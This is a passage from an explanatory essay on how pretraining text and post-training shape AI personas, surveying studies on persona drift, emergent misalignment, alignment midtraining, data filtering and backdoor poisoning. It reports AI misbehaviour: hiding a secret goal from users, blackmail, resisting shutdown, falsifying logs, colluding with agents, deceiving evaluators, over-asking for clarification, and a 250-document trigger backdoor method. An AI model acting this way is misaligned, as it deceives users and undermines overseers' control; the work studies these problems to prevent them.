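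Post-training selects a persona but, as Lu and colleagues put it, "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region. They simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges and tracked each model's position on the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more often it gave harmful answers to a later request. The character mattered too, as demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both lay about equally far from the Assistant.

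The researchers could limit the drift directly. If *h* is a layer's activation vector, *v* is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the Assistant, and τ is the lowest position they allow, they replace

*h* with *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the model's position *h*·*v* is 3, this adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. In two of the models, the method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability. A developer could use it in situations that no training example covers. But it only keeps the model close to the usual Assistant, so it can't supply a trait that the Assistant lacks.

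### A toxic character in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found undesirable characters. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, which made the models broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

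They compared activations before and after the fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other ten features responded to sarcasm or satire.

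Training on wrong advice had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. The toxic character is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of safety training, where a model could learn what a bad assistant is by learning what to avoid.

It is less clear that the character came from pretraining. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, so it was poorly suited to finding features that post-training had created. Marks and colleagues raise a more general form of this worry, which they call a streetlight effect. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret, and if so, the evidence would make the theory look better than it is.

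Researchers have found some features that exist only after post-training. In one comparison, by Minder and colleagues, these made up less than 1% of all features. But such features often concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, so they could still greatly affect how the model behaves.

### A secret goal of making paperclips

Some of the evidence comes from what models write. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the opening of its private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". It then planned how to hide this goal from the user and gave a harmless answer.

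An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a well-known thought experiment about badly chosen goals, and it is hard to imagine any part of Claude's training that would have rewarded making paperclips. The researchers' words had already asserted that Claude had a secret goal, and the model took the missing detail from the best-known story about an AI with something to hide. The example therefore doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal.

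Human characters appear in the same way. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

A sceptic could reply that the theory explains such results too easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and few are malicious. If training on insecure code had left models as friendly as before, a supporter could have used the characters in the corpus to explain that too. But the code in that experiment contained flaws that nobody had asked for, which looks more like sabotage than carelessness. The objection is weaker still against the model that used old bird names and then described the nineteenth century, because it is difficult to see how a supporter could have explained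 the opposite result. Even so, successful predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence for the theory.

### Traits with few precedents

Developers want some traits that few characters in the corpus have. Marks and colleagues mention ease with being switched off or modified, the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, comfort with having no lasting memory, and uncertainty about one's nature. A person of excellent character may have none of these. Most people would think it reasonable for a good person to resist being killed or having their values rewritten, so a developer who selects a good person from the corpus may get that resistance too.

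The few precedents for calmly accepting shutdown may bring unwanted traits with them. In stories, characters who calmly accept their own end include monks and martyrs, but also people in despair. A model trained only to accept shutdown could take on any of these characters. This may be one reason why Li and colleagues included arguments in their specification on self-preservation instead of just asking for acceptance.

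The Assistant is also an AI, and a model learns this early in post-training. Many AIs in fiction are bad examples, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Marks and colleagues, assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips. The base models that Lu and colleagues steered connected the Assistant with kind professionals, so the finished persona seems to draw on two groups of characters that behave very differently. As in the blackmail tests, which group has more influence may depend on the kind of text that the situation resembles.

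Developers can write the missing characters themselves. Stories about admirable AIs reduced misconduct in Anthropic's tests, and Tice and colleagues have changed the portrayal of AI in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues regard Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a new type of character, which post-training then draws out. To show why this could work, they mention a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin speaking. But speaking German is an easy trait to add because models have already seen plenty of German. It is much harder to describe how someone with a thousand copies should behave, and readers can't fill gaps in that description from experience.

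### Whose good character?

Even familiar virtues are associated with different traits and behavior in different places. In one country's writing, a considerate daughter may follow her own path and phone home often, while in another's she may marry the man her parents chose. A model trained to be considerate has to learn which other traits and behavior go with being considerate, presumably from the characters in its corpus.

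In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users from ten countries and in seven languages. Two other language models rated each piece of advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with answers from the same countries in the World Values Survey, converted to the same range. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and, by topic, for women's careers and arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

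The size of these gaps is uncertain because a survey answer about divorce and a rating of advice about an arranged marriage measure different things, even when both run from 1 to 5. In Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text. But Japan had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries, so giving every user the same advice would also have produced the lowest gap there, and could account for at least part of the result.

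*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which the values of five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that fell among those of Catholic European countries. Naming another country moved the answers towards it, but not far enough, and the answers varied much less than those of real people. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models reasoned about moral questions in much the same way across languages, and did not consistently follow the ethics of the people who speak them.

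None of this shows that the corpus is responsible, because post-training could produce the same skew. The people who rate answers often come from rich Western countries, and developers write their own ideals into their models' rules. Jeripity Venkata gives both Gemini's broad multilingual pretraining and the emphasis on autonomy in Claude's training as possible reasons why Gemini's advice was less individualist. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, someone would have to give the same character training to base models pretrained on different corpora.

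Models trained only on old text make such a test possible. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published up to 1930. Its makers also released a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). They turned the old model into an assistant using examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then improved it by reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge, which may have introduced some present-day manners.

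Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people talk to either this old model or GPT-5.5 and then guess whether it would call contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own. This belief weakened more among participants who talked to the old model than among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The experiment measured participants' beliefs, not the model's character, but it suggests that the old model's verdicts fell short of what participants expected from the past.

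*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a harsher example, from small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. One model, given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", produced an antisemitic stock figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one, given a neutral opening for a news item, produced a birth notice. The heading invited the prejudice, so this doesn't show how often it would appear unprompted. But respectable people of that period did hold such views, and a developer who trained one of these models to be an upright citizen might get those views too. Today's corpora must also combine respectability with prejudice, and it is hard for us to notice the prejudices we share.

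### What characters might leave out

If the Assistant's traits explained everything an AI assistant does, a developer would only have to get the character right. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much these traits explain, and describe a range of views. At one extreme is what they call the shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, in which the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals at all.

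An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A company trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is deceived although neither character is dishonest, so a developer who examined the characters would miss the deception.

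One of their experiments shows how hard it is to decide between these views. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the assistant's next task, with heads for a harmless puzzle about dice and tails for a program to poison a city's water. They ended the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the finished model favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model was usually close to even.

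The Assistant's preferences had affected another speaker's words. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired those preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. Either way, the experiment rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which the finished model only predicts what each speaker would plausibly write.

#### More reinforcement learning

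Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that characters explain most of an assistant's behaviour. The first is that post-training may teach a network little new. The second, a claim about inductive bias, is that reusing an existing character may be the simplest way to fit the post-training data. They compare this reuse to evolution, which tends to adapt existing limbs to new purposes rather than grow extra ones from scratch.

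Both reasons could weaken as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing any human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character from a corpus. The evidence on how much language models learn in post-training is mixed. In one study they struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they don't support with measurements, that the theory predicted behaviour at least as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though reinforcement learning had grown a great deal that year.

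Short runs of reinforcement learning seem to draw on existing characters. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A score contains far less information than a written answer, so most of the detail in the model's new behavior must have come from what it had already learned.

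Long training could also change the character without replacing it. If an agent keeps scoring well by leaving awkward facts out of its reports, its concept of honesty may broaden to allow this, even though it still sounds like the same honest assistant in conversation. A character that came from the corpus might change so much in this way that the corpus no longer helped to predict its behaviour.

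### Does a safe model need a human-like character?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much would be lost if models turned out to have strange motives. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce good scores in training. They argue that the world these drives favour most would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system could bring it about.

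Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but uncertain. Pretraining on human writing gives a model concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on, so training can attach its motives to them. Evolution couldn't attach our ancestors' motives to genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. But a model can know what honesty is without being honest, and some of what models write in their private reasoning looks very strange.

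His main reply is that the argument sets the wrong standard. A system that would reshape the world according to its own values would need almost perfect values. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motive for this is a refusal to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The refusal has to apply to the act itself, just as an honest person won't lie now even to prevent themselves from telling five lies later. It only has to outweigh whatever the system could gain by breaking it, and only in the situations the system meets. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike their training data.

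If this is right, developers depend less on finding a complete good character in the corpus. They might not need a precedent for being at ease with shutdown, because a plain refusal to interfere with it would be enough. But a system that also pursues a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its refusals don't cover. Carlsmith also accepts that strange motives make it harder for people to predict how a model will behave in a new case.

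The office agent shows how following a learned rule can differ from being conscientious. Suppose it has learned never to enter a code or password that its task didn't supply. It will leave Dana's password, the door code and the customer's bank login alone, as a conscientious colleague would. If it then finds a computer on which Dana is still logged in, a conscientious colleague would stop there too, but the agent's rule doesn't apply because it has nothing to enter.

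## Can developers steer uncovered behaviour by changing what a model reads?

If the characters in the corpus limit what character training can achieve, developers could change the corpus. They could add documents about AIs that behave well, or remove documents about AIs that behave badly, and then post-train the model as usual. In Dana's case this would count as control, provided none of the documents described an agent with someone else's password. Several groups tried this approach in 2026, and their results range from a large improvement to none.

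### The same model with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed most of the text about AI. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

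The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The bad action usually brings something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation.

Language models wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The textbook questions test implicit coverage better, because 2,800 documents about a situation come close to covering it explicitly.

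The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. In the tests after post-training, the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Questions with matching documents, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
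| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, so the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the textbook questions have the same format as the others and share many themes, such as deception and power-seeking. Removing text about AI helped less. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the bad action and decides against it, whereas the filtered data rarely shows an AI making such a decision.

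All four models had the same post-training, on more than two million conversations, and the gap between 34% and 9% remained. However, the safety examples in those conversations were mostly about people misusing a model, and few were about a model seeking power, so the documents could still help a lot. OLMo 2, a public model of about the same size that never saw these documents, chose the bad action 8% of the time under the same instruction. The comparison is rough because its pretraining and post-training were different, but documents about good AIs are clearly not the only way to get a low score.

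The documents also worked when the researchers added them late in training. They took the ordinary model after midtraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from good documents. After post-training, this model also chose badly 9% of the time, though it had read only about a tenth as much synthetic text.

### Does the effect wear off?

Ji and colleagues argued in 2025 that a post-trained model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining when trained further. If so, good pretraining text would act as a safeguard, because a model that lost its post-training would return to the good behaviour it learned from that text. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models mostly kept the behaviour they had after post-training. An early draft of the study had reported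 a clear drift back after a shorter run, but that result did not hold up with more data. The benefit of the good pretraining text therefore lasted, but the experiment provides no evidence that such text acts as a safeguard.

In a smaller experiment, the benefit did wear off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal among AI systems and successful institutions. They chose animal welfare partly because ordinary post-training includes little about it, so the documents' effect is easier to see. A language model then graded answers to 26 open questions. The model trained on the documents scored 77%, while a model trained on a similar number of sample conversations about animals scored 40%. The comparison favoured the documents, however, because they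 contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the conversations only 0.19 million.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both models on unrelated conversations. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 conversations, and both were about 52% after 5,000. They suggest the effect faded because they had added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. One of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiments is evidence against this, because it started from a base model and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the model's concern for animals. The small number of documents may be a better explanation, but nobody has tested that either.

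Part of the effect did extend to humans, whom the documents never mentioned. The model trained on these documents showed more compassion for people than a model trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after later fine-tuning.

### Which wording works?

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested how the wording of a document affects the position a model learns from it. They used 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one feature, such as moral vocabulary. In a pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, for instance, one passage mentions a moral duty to free it and the other a protocol for doing so. They trained copies of two base models on 100 passages of one type at a time. They then compared the probabilities that each copy gave to two prepared answers to a question:

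score = average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer − the same average for the other answer.

The two answers use nearly the same words about animals, so the score reflects the model's position more than its vocabulary.

On the smaller, one-billion-parameter model, confident claims raised the score by 0.19 compared with tentative ones, and moral vocabulary raised it by 0.17 compared with neutral wording. Emotional words, evaluations, narrative, severe harm and events in the present also raised it. Hedging lowered it by 0.14 and concrete sensory detail by 0.06. Writing in the first person made no difference. On a seven-billion-parameter model, nine of the ten effects went in the same direction, and six were statistically significant. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers who want to influence a model should assert a position and not merely describe a scene.

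The effects are less impressive relative to the models' starting points. Before any training on the passages, both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. The smaller model's score started at 0.77 and fell to 0.69 after confident passages and to 0.50 after tentative ones. Confident wording therefore lowered the score less than tentative wording did, but it didn't make the model more concerned about animals. Only passages with moral vocabulary, evaluations or severe harm, and passages that simply avoided hedging, raised the smaller model's score above its starting point.

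### A test on a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. The researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly. Each set had about 340 million tokens. A third copy got no such documents. All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

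On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good documents first and the one trained on bad documents last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The researchers also ran seven tests in chat form, including a blackmail scenario, a check against OpenAI's Model Spec and a set of real ChatGPT conversations that tend to bring out deception. On five tests, it made little difference whether the documents had been about good or bad AIs. The copy trained on documents about good AIs did better on blackmail, while the other copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

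When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The copy trained on good documents was the best at not colluding with another agent and not falsifying logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking a long document.

Documents about bad AIs did no harm in the chat tests, where models trained on either set of documents scored at least as well as models trained on neither. They seem to have helped in Tice and colleagues' study, where the model trained on them chose badly 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that any documents about misalignment make the subject more prominent to the model, so it learns good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress bad behaviour more easily if the model has already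 learned what such behaviour is. Neither group tested its explanation, and the results may be partly due to chance because each condition had only one training run. Developers still should not add such documents deliberately, because when Tice and colleagues added them only during or after midtraining, the models chose badly 42% to 43% of the time even after post-training.

### Gemini and the question "What is 1+1?"

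In June 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind reported trying to give Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, a list of good traits. They midtrained it on documents such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having the traits. They also fine-tuned it on sample chats in which the assistant showed those traits.

All the chats were single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice, and the tests were quite different. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client had delusions. In two others, it worked as an agent and faced either a threat to its own autonomy or pressure to break a constraint. In the last, another model spent five turns trying to make it violate one of the traits. The chats improved the results on all the tests, by amounts that ranged from slight to large. The documents improved the results on most of the tests, often adding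 to the chats' effect.

It took many weeks to get any benefit from the documents. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining also frequently damaged the model's abilities. A model that had already learned to chat could lose its ability to use tools when the team trained it on the documents. On a safety test, that failure looked much like declining to do something harmful. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained seemed to help, though the team did not test this separately.

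The chats were easier to get working but also had side effects. The team once wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they didn't teach the model to answer clear questions directly. A developer who writes hundreds of examples in which an agent asks about a stray password could similarly produce an agent that asks permission for everything.

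To find such patterns before training, the team had a language model read batches of examples, list recurring features and count them across the dataset. They found, for instance, that many answers began by validating the user's feelings. Removing these examples reduced the share of the model's answers that began this way from 26% to 20%, but did not affect how often the model went along with a client's delusions.

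### When later examples contradict the documents

These studies differ in too many ways for us to tell which differences matter by comparing them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied several conditions separately in an invented world where an AI assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the AI followed a charter that shared out the work fairly, and in the other it picked the cheapest crew. They midtrained each model on one of the two sets, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not distinguish between the two motives, as in the cheese experiment.

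The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted. The largest model had 110 billion parameters and had read 190 million tokens of documents. When the documents were about the charter, it followed the charter 90% of the time, and when they were about profit, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined what the model did in cases the later examples didn't cover.

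The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The model trained on the charter then followed it only 13% of the time, and the model trained on profit chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed it about as often as before.

A learner that fits its data ought to behave roughly this way, though Baines and colleagues find the result surprising. After the change, choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fails on 164, so the choice between the two rules is no longer left to what the model learned earlier. This is a practical problem for developers, who assemble post-training data from many sources and can't easily ensure that fewer than one example in fifty rewards the wrong motive.

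### Why do the results conflict?

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Model | Tokens of documents | Later training | Effect of good documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion, or 0.5 billion near the end | Conversations, some about safety | Large, on questions with two options |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Small on questions with two options, none on average for agents |
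| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Not reported | Chats, some showing the desired traits | Positive on most tests, including some with agents |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion parameters | 5 million | Up to 5,000 unrelated conversations | Large at first, then fading |
| Baines and colleagues | Up to 110 billion parameters | Up to 1 billion | Examples of the task | Large, unless later examples conflict |

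The results disagree partly because some tests were closer to the documents than others. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence for this because the same three copies differed on questions close to the documents and hardly differed on tests further away. The tests also varied in format and difficulty, which may have contributed. Tice and colleagues used only questions with two options, since their models were too small to work as agents. Their large effect might also have shrunk on OpenAI's tests.

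Agents did improve at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which distance can't explain. Both companies combined documents with chats that demonstrated good conduct, whereas OpenAI left such chats out. Baines and colleagues tested the value of demonstrations with a seven-rule charter, using fine-tuning examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. Documents about all seven raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules in general terms instead of giving worked examples. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning on examples of the others.

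The effect of demonstrations has been tested only in artificial settings. Their absence might explain OpenAI's result, but that is a guess. Checking it would require repeating OpenAI's experiment with safety chats added.

Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect of documents. After fine-tuning on voyages where both motives led to the same choice, a model that had read about the charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a control model. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same task, the difference fell to 8 points. In a version where the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

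However, the amount of reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. The advantage from Anthropic's documents lasted through reinforcement learning designed to teach harmlessness. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study, ordinary fine-tuning reduced concern for animals much more than reinforcement learning did. What the later training rewards may matter more. Training on harmlessness reinforces good character much more than training on mathematics and coding does. Nobody has directly compared these two kinds of training using the same documents and model.

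The number of tokens seems to matter less, at least above some minimum. Baines and colleagues varied it from 1 million to 1 billion, and found that the mix of later examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in token count. After post-training, Tice and colleagues got much the same result from half a billion tokens of documents as from 5.5 billion. OpenAI says its 340 million tokens may have been too few for its model, but this is untested.

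Tice and colleagues tested whether it matters when in training a model reads the documents. In models that had not yet been post-trained, documents added late changed answers more than documents spread throughout. After post-training, the models chose badly 9% of the time if the good documents had been present throughout, 14% if only in midtraining, and 9% if only after midtraining. These results give little reason to add the documents early. OpenAI suggests that the effects of earlier documents might survive reinforcement learning better, but nobody has tested this with a long run of reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used one random seed for each condition, so the difference between 9% and 14% may be due to chance.

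### Removing text

So far, the developers have mostly added text, but companies also remove it, usually to limit what a model can do. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

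According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security-related data from the new model's midtraining and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot built the new model on K3, so the cuts came too late to affect the original pretraining. Ordinary programming is also a likely source of the remaining skill, since understanding how a program manages memory is much of what it takes to attack one. If so, the model generalizes to hacking in the way developers hope it will generalize to good conduct, and removing examples of a behaviour doesn't remove its implicit coverage.

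Removal works better for knowledge that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), developers filtered unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore it with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the pretraining data and also repeatedly adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on such text, their one-billion-parameter model then needed fine-tuning on more than 20 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone. Filtering alone was also more durable than trying to make a finished model forget.

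A filter can't take out a disposition as it can a piece of knowledge, and removing text about bad AIs may leave a model without a clear idea of how to act. On personality tests, Tice and colleagues' filtered model gave more answers suggesting traits such as narcissism than the unfiltered model did. They attribute this to a poor understanding of the role, which brought its answers closer to chance. Their filter was also crude. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and from the midtraining data it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking, apparently because the guest had imagined a war between humans and another intelligent species. When they added documents about well-behaved AIs, also filtering the data brought little further benefit after post-training.

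### How useful is this control?

To steer Dana's agent, a developer could write documents about AI systems that respect limits on access, explaining why they do and showing how they do so in different jobs. The developer could then add chats in which an assistant behaves the same way. On present evidence, this combination has a fair chance of steering the agent in a job that neither the documents nor the chats describe, but the documents alone would probably not be enough. The developer would also have to check the rest of post-training, because a few coding tasks that reward an agent for finishing by any available means, including with credentials it happens to find, might undo the effect.

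This kind of control is imprecise. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three language models the same templates for writing documents about animals. Training on one model's documents led to a score of 47%, while training on the other two models' documents led to scores of 37% and 38%. Genre can also matter. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include admirable AIs, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. These and other stories worked far less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, although Anthropic had found fictional stories useful. Tice and colleagues suspect that too much of the text dealt with plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply the lesson elsewhere, but they tested neither idea.

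Training one of their models from scratch took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost around $35,000. Repeating the pretraining of a commercial model just to change the documents would cost vastly more. Documents added late in training work about as well, so a developer can instead reuse a pretrained model and try many versions of the documents. The Gemini team's experience suggests that most of the cost would then be staff time.

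The measured side effects are moderate. Tice and colleagues' models trained on good documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout training, but only to 63% when they came at the end. Some of these differences might be due to random seeds. The models' broad personality traits hardly changed, which suggests the documents had a fairly narrow effect.

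The good documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, every one became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After the financial advice, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If a company adapts the office agent to its own work with a small, carelessly assembled dataset, the agent could lose the good conduct that the documents helped produce.

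## Which can be inspected better, the training examples or the model's prior?

A developer whose agent had lost its good conduct in this way would want to detect the problem before it affected customers. They could inspect the data, the model's learned state (its parameters and the activations they produce), or its behaviour on tests kept out of training. Alignment examples are far easier to read than a pretraining corpus, but reading them reveals less than one might expect about what the model will do. Their advantage also shrinks when the developer inspects the learned state, because the effects of alignment training aren't stored separately from what the model learned before.

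### Who can read the data

The developer of Dana's agent wrote or bought the refusals, and can count, search and read them. But many companies start from a base model that another company trained, so the developer may have no access to the pretraining corpus, as was the case for Vetter and colleagues.

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has released the training data for its Olmo models, including Olmo 3, and copies of the models saved during training. For the largest of the earlier OLMo 2 models, Liu and colleagues count 3.08 billion documents in pretraining, 81 million in midtraining and 1.7 million in post-training.

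For most commercial models, outsiders have only the summaries required by law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it covers the main kinds of source and the most heavily scraped websites. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. Neither law requires developers to publish the documents themselves. A summary could show that a model was trained on web pages, books and code, but not whether its training data included more office security policies than thrillers.

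### Two hundred and fifty documents

Access to the whole corpus would not solve the problem, because a handful of documents can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents an attacker would have to plant to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data.

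A hundred planted documents were not enough to make the models write gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of planted documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training data.

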